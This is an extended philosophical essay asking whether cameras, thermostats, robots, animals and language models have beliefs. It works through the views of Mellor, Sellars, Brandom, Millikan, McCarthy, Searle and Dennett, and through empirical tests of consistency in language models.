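A thermostat is harder to exclude. When its metal strip registers 18°, the furnace comes on if the dial is set to 20° but stays off if it is set to 16°. So the strip's effect depends on the setting, much as a belief's effect depends on a desire. Mellor can answer that combining with desires is only part of what defines beliefs, which also have perceptual causes and affect one another. Ava's belief that the room is cold might make her light a fire, fetch a jumper or leave the butter out to soften, depending on what else she wants and believes, whereas the strip can only help to switch a furnace on or off. The difference is large, but it looks like one of degree, and Mellor's argument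 doesn't establish how many desires a state must be able to combine with to be a belief.

Mellor concedes that the combination also doesn't explain a belief's content. If he believes that it is raining and wants to keep dry, he will take his umbrella whether or not it is raining. The belief has the same effects when it is false, so its effects can't determine what would make it true. Its causes can't either, because there are too many of them and we can mistake what we see. Mellor suggests looking instead at when actions succeed. An action achieves its aim when all the beliefs it was based on are true, so the conditions for success should at least help to determine the content of those beliefs.

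Mellor denies that the states of his optic nerves are beliefs, but he thinks they may still be representations. Varying with the light isn't enough to make them representations. A bubble's volume varies with its temperature, but nobody thinks it represents that temperature. The liquid in a thermometer does represent a temperature, because people use it to produce beliefs about temperature. A photograph represents a landscape for a similar reason. Mellor's general condition is that a representation was made, or evolved, to produce attitudes such as beliefs. The early stages of vision meet this condition because they evolved to give us beliefs about what is in front of us.

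By this standard, a television camera's signal represents the tomato, because engineers designed it to show viewers what is in the studio. This is why it seems natural to say the camera has got the colour wrong when the picture comes out green. But the signal is a representation only because there are viewers who can form beliefs. Explaining belief as a special kind of representation therefore requires a different account of representation, to avoid circularity. Mellor avoids it by defining belief in terms of what it does.

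### Knowing what follows

A trained parrot can say "that's red" whenever it sees something red, and an engineer can make a photocell do the same by connecting it to a recording. According to another proposal, both lack any grasp of what follows from saying that something is red.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars approaches the question through knowledge. He considers the "thermometer view", on which someone who says "this is green" expresses knowledge if the remark comes from a reliable tendency to say it when, and only when, looking at something green in standard conditions. Sellars accepts that such remarks have a kind of authority, because other people can infer from them that something green is there. But he thinks the speaker must also recognise this authority. Someone can know by looking that a tie is green only if they know that remarks like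 theirs are reliable signs of green things. So nobody could know a fact by observation without also knowing other facts.

This seems to lead to a regress. Jones could only have learned that his remarks were reliable from earlier observations, and those would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replies that Jones needs to know *now* that he made such remarks in the past when green things were present, but he needn't have known it at the time. As a small child he could have uttered the same words in the same circumstances without yet expressing knowledge. On this view, calling a state knowledge places it in what Sellars calls "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing what is happening inside someone.

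Brandom extends the point to belief in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*. He separates two abilities a person uses to report that something is red: responding reliably to red things and applying a concept. A parrot trained to say "red" has the first. Even a lump of iron has something like it, since it in a sense classifies its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. But the parrot doesn't apply a concept, because it doesn't treat "red" as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". A person who says that a tomato is red takes on a commitment that can support further claims and may need support itself.

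Brandom retells a story from Sellars about John, who sells ties. After the shop gets electric lights, he keeps calling blue ties green and discovers his mistake in daylight. He learns to say that a tie *looks* green instead of saying that it *is* green, which reveals his inclination to call it green without endorsing the claim. The circuit with the recording cannot do this, but the imagined kitchen robot, which isn't fooled by the red lamp, does roughly what John does.

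A real case also supports the idea that one sentence isn't enough for a belief. *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* describes Mrs. T, who was interested in politics as a young woman and was shocked by President McKinley's assassination in 1901. In old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, or what an assassination or dying was. Nearly everyone who considered the case thought she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

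Her case is also awkward for some versions of functionalism. Suppose that her brain stored beliefs as sentences, and that her illness erased most of them but left the one about McKinley intact. That sentence would still have produced the usual inferences if the others had come back. So a theory that identifies beliefs only by the effects they *would* have in combination with others implies that she kept the belief. The theory could instead require her to actually have many related beliefs, but there is no clear minimum number. An eight-year-old who says that E = mc² has very few of a physicist's beliefs about energy, and we are inclined to say both that the child and the physicist believe the same thing and that they don't.

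A programmer could connect the photocell to a short list of rules, so that the device prints "coloured" and "not green" after "red", and gives "it is scarlet" as a possible reason. Brandom would say that the device still doesn't commit itself to anything, and that we are the ones who draw the inferences. This reply depends on what commitment is, and Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom hasn't explained it clearly enough. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, but Laurier argues that this comparison can't be right, and doubts that commitment, as Brandom explains it, involves norms at all. If Laurier is right, it is much less clear what the device with the rules lacks, other than more rules.

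Most people will find it harder to accept what the proposal implies about animals. Following Sellars, Brandom holds that to grasp a concept is to master a word. On this view, a dog that waits at the door when it hears the car applies no concepts, so it doesn't believe that its owner is home. In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom distinguishes sentience, the awareness we share with cats, from the mere responsiveness we share with thermostats, and both from sapience, which involves understanding. This distinction is sensible, but sentience alone doesn't explain why the dog goes to the door and not to its bowl. The most natural explanation is that it believes something about the door. Brandom's condition may be a good account of the beliefs that people express in words, but too strict for belief in general.

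Unlike the parrot, a text-only language model can say what follows from a tomato's being red and what would count against it, but it never responds to a red thing. Brandom calls the parrot's responses "blind" and says that inferences between sentences would be "empty" if nothing in the language were a response to the world. Text written by people who have seen tomatoes may or may not link the model to the world well enough. A camera would at least provide a more direct link.

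### Functions with a history

Ruth Millikan's theory can credit the dog with beliefs, because it doesn't require a believer to have words. She calls it "biosemantics" (Polo Camacho and Symons, 2021, *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*), and it explains what a representation means by its biological role in the life of an organism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls theories of this kind teleological, because they hold that content depends at least partly on functions.

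Millikan (1989) argues in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that a thing's function comes from its history. Very roughly, a heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helps explain why hearts like it exist today. A diseased heart that can't pump still has this function. A new thing can also derive a function from whatever produced it or uses it. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that acquires the function of driving a particular screw into a particular piece of wood because somebody intends to use it for that.

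On this theory, a representation needs one mechanism that produces it and another that uses it, and in the basic cases the two have evolved together. What the representation means depends mostly on the mechanism that uses it. *Teleosemantics (2016)* gives the example of monkeys' alarm calls. If monkeys respond to a certain call by running up a tree, and this has helped them survive when a leopard was nearby, then the call means that there is a leopard, even when a nervous monkey makes it because of a shadow.

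This gives Millikan a better answer than Dretske's to the disjunction problem. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that she doesn't tie content to what is statistically normal because too many different causes can be normal. A red face, for example, may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment. In her example, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others of danger. Most slaps could be false alarms and still mean danger, because diving for cover has benefited beavers only when there was danger.

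A television camera's signal also has a function, which it gets from the camera's designers. But only the viewers use the pictures it produces, so a misleading picture may give a viewer a false belief without the camera having one.

Some very simple organisms satisfy Millikan's account. Certain bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them towards deeper water, where there is little of the oxygen that harms them. The pull of the magnets represents the direction of safe water, and a bar magnet held near the dish can make it misrepresent that direction. Millikan, like almost everyone, doesn't think these bacteria have beliefs. She thinks human beliefs differ from such simple representations in several ways, including their role in inference. Her theory of function explains how a state can be about something and be wrong about it, but a creature needs more than that to have beliefs.

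The best-known objection concerns a creature with no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of him. Suppose that it produces a copy of Nadia instead. The copy picks out the ripe tomatoes and says why she chose them, but nothing in her has been selected for anything, so on Millikan's theory she has no beliefs, as Millikan accepts. One could defend the theory by saying that beliefs, like hearts, are a biological kind defined by its history, and that our intuitions about impossible accidents are poor evidence. Still, it is odd that the copy could cook dinner as well as Nadia without believing that there is any food in the house.

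Machines don't usually arise by accident, so the swamp case matters less for them than the question of which histories can give a state a function. Millikan holds that learning, as well as natural selection, can produce functions. Training keeps the changes to a network that reduce its errors. This resembles selection, so it might give the network's states functions that no engineer had in mind. But people train networks for their own purposes, and a critic could say that the resulting states serve the engineers' purposes, as a screwdriver serves a carpenter's.

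Philosophers disagree about how much theories like these have achieved. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University. They said it was accepted wisdom there that the attempts by Dretske, Millikan, Jerry Fodor and others had failed, and that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The writer thought these attempts had made important progress without solving everything. Millikan's treatment of the beaver seems to be an example of such progress, though it doesn't tell us which representations are beliefs.

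### Four cases

The table applies each condition to four cases. The plain camera is the one in the television studio. The face-detecting camera has software that learned from pictures and draws boxes around faces. The colour-sorting robot also learned from pictures to tell ripe tomatoes from green ones, and its arm puts whichever kind the operator selects into a crate. The dog is an ordinary pet.

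| What the condition requires | Plain camera | Face-detecting camera | Colour-sorting robot | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding detail to classify | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A role acquired through learning (Dretske) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combining with desires to cause action (Mellor) | No | No | Only if the operator's setting counts as a desire | Yes |
| Grasping reasons and consequences (Sellars and Brandom) | No | No | No | No |
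| A function for something that uses the state (Millikan) | Only for viewers | Only for the camera's users | Perhaps, if training gives its states functions of their own | Yes |

A "yes" means that the case meets that condition, but it may still not have beliefs. Dretske and Millikan both say that beliefs have further features.

All the conditions imply that the plain camera has no beliefs, so the television-camera argument gives no reason to prefer one condition to another. Other cases are more useful for choosing between them. If the face-detecting camera has no beliefs, belief must require more than a learned role, and if dogs do have beliefs, it must require less than Brandom says. Mellor's condition fits both judgements, which is a good reason to take it seriously.

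The robot is a difficult case because its only "desire" is a switch setting. It picks up a red tomato when set to collect ripe ones, and leaves the same tomato where it is when set to collect green ones. Its colour state therefore combines with the setting to cause action, as the strip does in a thermostat. But nothing else in the robot supports the setting or competes with it. A dog, by contrast, may want both to eat its dinner and to stay by the fire, and how it responds to the sound of a tin opening depends on both desires.

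### Agents built on language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply theories of belief and desire to language agents, which have much more going on inside them than a colour sorter. A language agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that stores what the agent observes, remembers, wants and plans as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say a language model can't form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself.

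Their main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues put in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent starts with a description of its job, relationships and goals. The program keeps a running record of the agent's observations, and the model scores them for importance and picks out those relevant to the agent's situation. The model also draws general conclusions from them and writes a daily plan, which it can revise as things happen. One agent, which began with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their suggestions.

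Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories. One of them is dispositionalism, in the version that Robert Stalnaker gives:

- Desiring something is a tendency to do what would help to bring it about, provided that one's beliefs are true.
- Believing something is a tendency to do what would help to get one what one wants, provided that this belief and one's others are true.

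Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, as Mellor's argument would lead one to expect. The agent fits this definition because its invitations and questions would tend to produce a successful party if its records about the town were correct. It also meets Mellor's condition more convincingly than the robot does, since the same record that a neighbour likes music could lead it to invite the neighbour to a party or to look for a quieter house, depending on its goals. Interpretationism supports the same conclusion, because the agent's conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party.

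Representationalism requires more inner structure, since it holds that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content and the right causal powers. Fodor's version requires states that can be true or false, have causal powers and largely conform to everyday generalisations about belief and desire. The agent's stored sentences can be true or false, and they help determine what it does. Philosophers have long debated whether people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that these agents do so in English.

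Being true or false may not be enough to make the sentences in the agent's memory beliefs. The label "red tomatoes" on a crate can also be true or false, and Mellor thinks that written words get their content from the attitudes that people use them to produce. If the agent's sentences get their content only in this way, they are notes about Smallville that we can read, and the agent may believe none of them.

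But the agent's memory does more than a label on a crate. If someone changes the café's opening time in a stored sentence from nine to ten, the agent may arrive later, tell a neighbour the new time and move another appointment. No single entry in Block's lookup table would have effects like these. The agent's use of these sentences to guide its own actions would matter on an account like Millikan's, in which the user of a representation helps to determine its content. She would still ask whether the agent's history had given the sentences that function. Searle would say that the program only rearranges symbols. A camera and an arm would be a partial answer to him, but the Smallville agents have neither, since their whole world reaches them as text.

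Functionalists can't say whether a machine has beliefs until they specify the role that a belief must play. David Lewis proposed to find that role in the platitudes of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that designers built language agents to work this way, so on Lewis's account these agents would seem to have beliefs.

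On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without experience would be at best a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that they know of no argument that this view explains more than a dispositionalism that leaves out experience. The hedonic theory of desire holds that desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. An agent that couldn't feel pleasure would therefore have no desires. By Mellor's standard, it would have no beliefs either, because there would be no desires for them to combine with. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt the hedonic theory because they can conceive of someone who acts from duty without feeling any pleasure.

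Psychofunctionalism more directly threatens the conclusion that language agents have beliefs. It defines belief by its role in an empirical theory of how human minds work, and a language agent may work too differently to have any state in that role. The usual objection is that psychofunctionalism is chauvinistic, because Block's Martians, whose psychology differs from ours, might have no beliefs by its standard, however well they argued and planned.

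## Belief as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationists can credit Block's Martians with beliefs without knowing how the Martians' minds work. It is enough that we can predict what the Martians will do from what they seem to believe and want. This view risks attributing beliefs too widely, rather than chauvinism, because we can predict a thermostat's behaviour in the same way.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

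John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", accepted that thermostats have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguished whether it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something from whether it is useful. The claim is *legitimate* if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* if it helps us understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

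McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He credited it with three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and with the goal of making the room OK. He credited it with no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. The thermostat needn't understand the concept of being too cold, because "the room is too cold" is a sentence in our language that we are only using to describe a state of the device.

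McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe these beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he was partly trying to provoke people. But he did use such talk to think through a fault in his own heating. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken, and the actual problem was a stuck valve that prevented the controller from turning off the hot water.

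Ascribing beliefs is more useful with complicated programs, even for someone who has the complete code. Simulating a program may be far too slow, and its state at a given moment is usually hard to observe. McCarthy's example is a system that shares one computer among many users. If it doesn't run someone's program, an engineer might guess that it believes the user has used up his quota or has just had his turn. The engineer can often test these guesses without understanding much of the code.

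McCarthy thought that we should judge a whole set of ascribed beliefs together. A good set, roughly, meets these conditions:

- It includes the obvious consequences of its members.
- It changes sensibly, mostly through observation, communication and inference.
- It is as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- The machine believes what it asserts, unless we have credited it with a goal that involves lying.
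- It contains no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does.

The last condition excludes stones, which do nothing that needs explaining. McCarthy also found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, though cars are more complex than thermostats.

McCarthy compared finding the right set of beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We never prove that a solution is unique, but a long cryptogram almost never has two. A very short one may, and a thermostat is like a very short cryptogram. McCarthy offered a second reading, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he couldn't say which reading was better.

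### Searle's objection

Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy replied that it had three, one for a room that is too hot, one for a room that is too cold and one for a room at the right temperature. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the story, in which Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage.

Searle objected in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that a thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", is not a candidate for real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He argued that if thermostats had beliefs, so would telephones and light switches, and a science of the mind could no longer explain the difference between things that have minds and things that don't. He thought we speak metaphorically when we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that the metaphor comes naturally because tools are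 extensions of our own purposes.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs. He thought ascribing beliefs was useful only when it was the best way to express what someone knows about a system. For example, we can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

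This answers the objection that minds would be everywhere. But the child and an engineer know different things about the same thermostat, and the engineer may not find it useful to ascribe beliefs to it. So usefulness alone can't settle whether the thermostat has beliefs, and McCarthy also needs the ascription to be legitimate.

That is doubtful by his own definition. A belief that the room is too cold can affect a person's behaviour in many ways, whereas a thermostat can only operate a switch, so when we ascribe this belief to both, we learn much less about the thermostat than about the person.

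Searle's argument isn't decisive either. He says he is asserting without argument that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. Mellor declined to rely on such intuitions even about his own retinas. Searle's list of the forms belief can take also fits human adults better than it fits dogs, whose beliefs are presumably never superstitious in the way people's are.

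In *Themes from John Searle* (1987), McCarthy softened his use of the word "belief" slightly. He spoke of "weak" mental qualities, internal states that correlate with behaviour in *some* of the ways that human beliefs do, though the distinction between weak and genuine ones wasn't clear to him. He also argued that the simple thermostat is on a continuum with systems that people would find hard to describe without mentioning beliefs. Suppose a heating system adjusts each room to suit whoever is in it. You might warn a child that if she carries her grandfather's pipe into her room, the system will think he is there and warm the room to his liking. This is more like a belief than the thermostat's state is, because the system combines a clue about who is present with stored information about his preferences.

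### Dennett's intentional stance

McCarthy noted that Daniel Dennett had expressed very similar views in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Dennett later developed them into the best-known version of interpretationism. His *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do.

- The *physical stance* works from what a thing is made of and the laws of nature. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
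- The *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what its design requires. It tells us when an alarm clock will ring, whether the clock contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but it is no help if somebody has pumped the clock full of liquid helium.
- The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

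Dennett works out what an agent ought to believe by starting with the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer had good reason to trust.

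Dennett holds that to be a believer just is to be a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way. He still considers belief perfectly objective, because we don't choose whether the strategy works. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, and it fails. If it worked for some people, that would be a surprising fact about them.

The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and Dennett says it also works on clams, chess computers and thermostats. It even has some success with lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second best.

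The word "voluminously" matters here. We can make one or two predictions of this kind about lightning, but as many as we like about a friend, most of them far better than chance. The philosopher Mark Richard pressed Dennett to explain why a lectern isn't a believer too, since anyone can predict that it will stay where it is. In *Get Real* (1994), Dennett answered that the intentional stance has no advantage over the physical stance for predicting a lectern, and that no single successful prediction counts for much.

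### Superficialism

Dennett's view is one form of what Schwitzgebel calls superficialism, the view that belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, such as how someone acts and would act. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains her behaviour, but being an extravert consists in acting and reacting as extraverts do. Someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted.

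He argues for this by imagining two friends who act, feel and reason alike on some subject but have different inner workings. Suppose we said that one of them "believes" and the other only "schmelieves". We would soon want a word for what they share, and that word would be more useful than the other two, because we ask what people believe in order to find out what they will do, feel and infer.

This is a good argument about which concept we need in everyday life. It is less convincing as an argument that inner workings never matter, since anyone who counted only outward behaviour would have to credit Block's lookup-table machine with beliefs. Dennett isn't troubled by such cases because he doesn't think a theory of belief has to cover everything that is logically possible. He agrees that a brain full of sawdust couldn't sustain beliefs, but his reason is that sawdust couldn't produce the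 right behaviour in our world.

### What the camera's wiring leaves out

If we say that the studio camera believes the tomato is red and wants to show viewers its true colour, we can predict that it will send the signal for red. But anyone who knows the equation for the brightness signal can predict the exact voltages, even for shades that have no name.

Given what McCarthy said about thermostats, he might have called the ascription true but not useful. But the camera fits his conditions less well than the thermostat, because it does nothing to achieve a goal. McCarthy also described a program that could reason about what it saw, using a television camera that gave it three colour intensities for each point in a 512 by 512 grid. The program's beliefs were sentences, some of which stated what those numbers represented. He didn't count the numbers themselves as beliefs.

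Dennett's remarks suggest that the ascription is simply false. In *Get Real*, he considers a camera obscura, a dark room with a pinhole that throws an image of the street onto the opposite wall. The image contains information about the street, but the room doesn't see anything, and neither does a camcorder that is switched on but not recording. A recording camcorder comes closer, because it keeps a trace for later use, but it still doesn't do enough with the information to count as seeing. Dennett thinks a real seer must in some way classify what is in front of it. If a camera doesn't even see the tomato, it presumably has no beliefs about its colour.

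Even if the ascription predicts nothing that the wiring doesn't, that alone doesn't make it false. A complete description of Nadia's brain would presumably predict everything she does, so the same reasoning would also rule out ascribing beliefs to her.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a better reason. He agrees that every animal movement has a chemical explanation, which is deeper and more precise than an explanation by belief. But chemical explanations can leave out what different episodes have in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That description covers all the facts, and beliefs would add nothing. Another animal might dig, climb, wait or steal in response to very different sights and smells, where the only thing its actions have in common is that each is a likely way to get food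 in the circumstances. No single chemical description picks out just those actions. According to Bennett, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when they unify it in this way. He calls this the unity condition.

The animal may mistakenly snap at a piece of bark that looks like a fly, so Bennett counts any situation that is relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to one in which it could get food. His condition also helps to identify *what* an animal wants. If a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want the others to think there is a leopard, or it may just want them to climb a tree. To show that it wants them to think there is a leopard, we would need cases in which the cry was likely to get them to use the information in some other way.

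Bennett thinks adopting this condition would have saved Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". A thermostat has one kind of input and one kind of output, and so does a camera. McCarthy could object that the three beliefs he ascribes to thermostats unify something, because thermostats that measure temperature in different ways all have them. But those thermostats all turn on the heat when the room is colder than the setting, and the design stance already captures that similarity.

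The kitchen robot is different because its beliefs about the colours of things could explain what fetching a tomato and allowing for the light of a red lamp have in common, which no range of voltages could explain.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Nobody has built that robot, but language models already give interpretationists plenty of behaviour to predict. Smolin and Wilder tested how much of it a single degree of belief can account for. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

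- Patients from a US health survey, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease.
- Games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model sees what one innocent player has seen and has to judge another player.
- Social science experiments, in which the model has to judge which of two conditions gave the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three concerned likelihood, and the model answered them with a number, a point on a five-point scale or one of five ranges. The other 13 called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these left the standard to the model, and the other 12 set it in one of three ways. These three instructions, for instance, are equivalent:

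1. Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33%.
2. Decide whether to screen, given that missing a real case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.
3. Decide whether to accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. Weighing the two kinds of mistake gives the same threshold. The researchers also used ratios of 4, 9 and 19, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

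They then supposed that a single hidden number, z, stands for the model's degree of belief in each case. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z), with β greater than 0,

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case in a domain, so only z changes from patient to patient. Together, α and β fix the threshold at which a yes becomes more likely than a no, and β alone fixes how sharply the answers change around it.

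For example, suppose the threshold is 20%. If β is 3, the model outputs yes 8% of the time when z is 10%, and 83% of the time when z is 30%. If β is 1, those figures become 31% and 63%, so the decisions depend much less on the belief.

The formula is deliberately simple, because with enough freedom in how answers depend on z, one number could encode any behaviour. In this formula, a stronger belief that the patient is ill can only make a yes more likely, and z has to account for everything the answers to different prompts have in common.

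Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on cases they had not used to fit it. They estimated z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is roughly how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions for the highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Weaker models were much less predictable.

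For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three ways of setting the standard and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two domains and tested it on another. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For these models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

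The weaker models were more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have something like degrees of belief, without holding them directly as probabilities.

Most of the prompts in the researchers' published catalogue tell the model to give its reasoning before its answer. A capable model might therefore estimate a probability in writing each time and compare it with the threshold. If so, z describes an estimate that the model reliably reaches but need not have stored anywhere. This doesn't rule out belief, since people often form an opinion only when asked.

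Smolin and Wilder grant that none of this need convince a sceptic. They also warn that whatever functions as belief in a model may work quite differently from belief in a person.

### Could a camera pass the same test?

The test can't be applied to an ordinary thermostat, because it has only one output, which leaves no others to predict. But a device that passes is easy to build. The camera's R−Y signal could be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and connected to a dial and 15 lamps that each come on at a different level. The dial reading would then predict every lamp without error. A hospital's risk calculator with 16 displays would do just as well on the actual kidney patients.

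High concordance therefore shows that a system's answers fit together, but not that the system has beliefs. The result is still interesting for language models because their answers could easily have failed to fit together, as weaker models' answers often did.

A stricter test would exclude the camera if it used instructions that nobody had prepared the system to follow, but not if it only added more lamps. For the camera, an engineer has to set the level for every lamp in advance, which includes working out that a bet at 2:1 calls for the same level as a 33% threshold. The language models received each instruction as a sentence and had to work out what it implied.

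Bennett's condition also requires variety in the evidence. A blood test, a doctor's letter or a remark from the patient's daughter should all be able to change the same degree of belief. The Werewolf games partly meet this requirement because the evidence there is whatever the players say, whereas the camera's signal changes only with the light.

Finally, beliefs affect one another. If a model comes to believe that a patient has diabetes, its answers about diet, eyesight and medicines should change too. One number per case can't show whether this happens, so researchers would have to change a single piece of evidence and track the answers on many subjects. Both the risk calculator and the camera with the lamps would fail that test.

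The experiment comes close to meeting a further requirement, Mellor's condition that beliefs combine with desires, because the same z leads to different decisions when the stakes change. But the researchers set the stakes, much as a householder sets a thermostat.

### "It only predicts words"

Some objections apply to language models in particular, however well attributing beliefs to them predicts their answers. Someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon wants to know a fact about the Moon. According to Shanahan, the bare model really answers the question of which words are likely to come next, given the text it was trained on. "Neil Armstrong" answers both questions, but Shanahan denies that knowing which words are likely is the same as knowing what happened. He adds that nothing counts as a belief about the world, in the full sense, unless the believer can revise it in light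 of evidence from the world.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply to arguments of this kind in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), which defends the view that systems such as ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions. They call it a fallacy to conclude that a system has no beliefs because it is "just" a word predictor. Similarly, "Nadia is just a collection of cells" would be a true description of her at one level, but it wouldn't show that she had no beliefs at another.

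This is a good answer to the first half of Shanahan's objection. It doesn't answer the second half, but that half counts against only some systems. A model that receives only a typed question cannot check whether the pot is full of water, but one that can search the web, run a program or look through a camera does get evidence from the world. For such a model, the remaining question is whether it revises its answers as it should.

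Cappelen and Dever also have a positive argument, which starts from what almost everybody says about ChatGPT, for instance that it answers questions and makes suggestions. They maintain that these descriptions are literally true, not metaphor or pretence. Answering a question normally involves knowing the answer, and knowing something involves believing it.

The argument relies heavily on its first step. We also say an adding machine gives the answer to a sum, and Searle would point out that we don't conclude from this that it knows any arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could say that ChatGPT answers questions in a fuller sense, because it can explain an answer, defend it or take it back. That seems true, but then the argument depends mostly on the range of ChatGPT's behaviour and very little on the verb "answer".

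### Playing a part

A chatbot asked to play a medieval doctor will recommend bleeding for a fever. Shanahan has argued that chatbots are always playing a part, even when they play the helpful assistant. His example is a guessing game in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, so it seems never to have had a particular object in mind.

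The guessing game is good evidence that the chatbot was wrong when it said it had thought of something. But it doesn't show that the chatbot has no beliefs, just as a person's bluff doesn't show that the person has none.

An interpretationist can often distinguish a chatbot's beliefs from those of the character it is playing. Suppose a chatbot playing a medieval doctor recommends bleeding for a fever, but drops the act and gives modern advice when the user says her son really does have a high fever. We could have predicted both replies by supposing that it believed all along that bleeding was useless and that the user wanted a performance. If it stayed in character whatever she said, we would have much less reason to distinguish its beliefs from the doctor's. The view that a model never stops acting implies that nothing it does would reveal a performer's own opinion, and researchers can test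 this by varying the part and the stakes.

### Answers that shift

A belief should also survive a change of subject. Schwitzgebel suggests that a language model has a belief*, his term for a state with the behavioural side of belief, if it does roughly the following:

- It consistently gives the answer when someone asks directly.
- It often uses the information when it is relevant to something else.
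- It rarely contradicts the answer or claims not to know.
- It draws the obvious conclusions.
- It keeps to the answer unless new evidence turns up.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel found that chatbots often failed these conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes said it preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes said the reverse, and sometimes declined to choose. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese, it said iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. But the models of the time were consistent about common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

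These failures suggest that a model has no belief* about waffles, but it could still have one about Paris. People, too, can have firm beliefs about one subject and make up their minds afresh each time about another. Smolin and Wilder's results also suggest that this inconsistency has decreased as models have improved, at least for judgements of probability. Their experiment provides little evidence about Schwitzgebel's second and fourth conditions, which concern how a belief affects answers on other subjects.

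### What the believer is

Suppose two people send the same photograph of a tomato to the same language model at the same moment. Ava tells it that the tomato is made of wax, and Nadia tells it nothing. The model advises Nadia to make a salad and Ava not to. If the believer is the network, the trained numbers that both conversations use, it seems to believe both that the tomato is edible and that it isn't. If each conversation is a separate believer, there is no contradiction, but there are millions of believers, and most last a few minutes. A third candidate for the believer is the persona, such as the helpful assistant or the medieval doctor, which can appear in many conversations.

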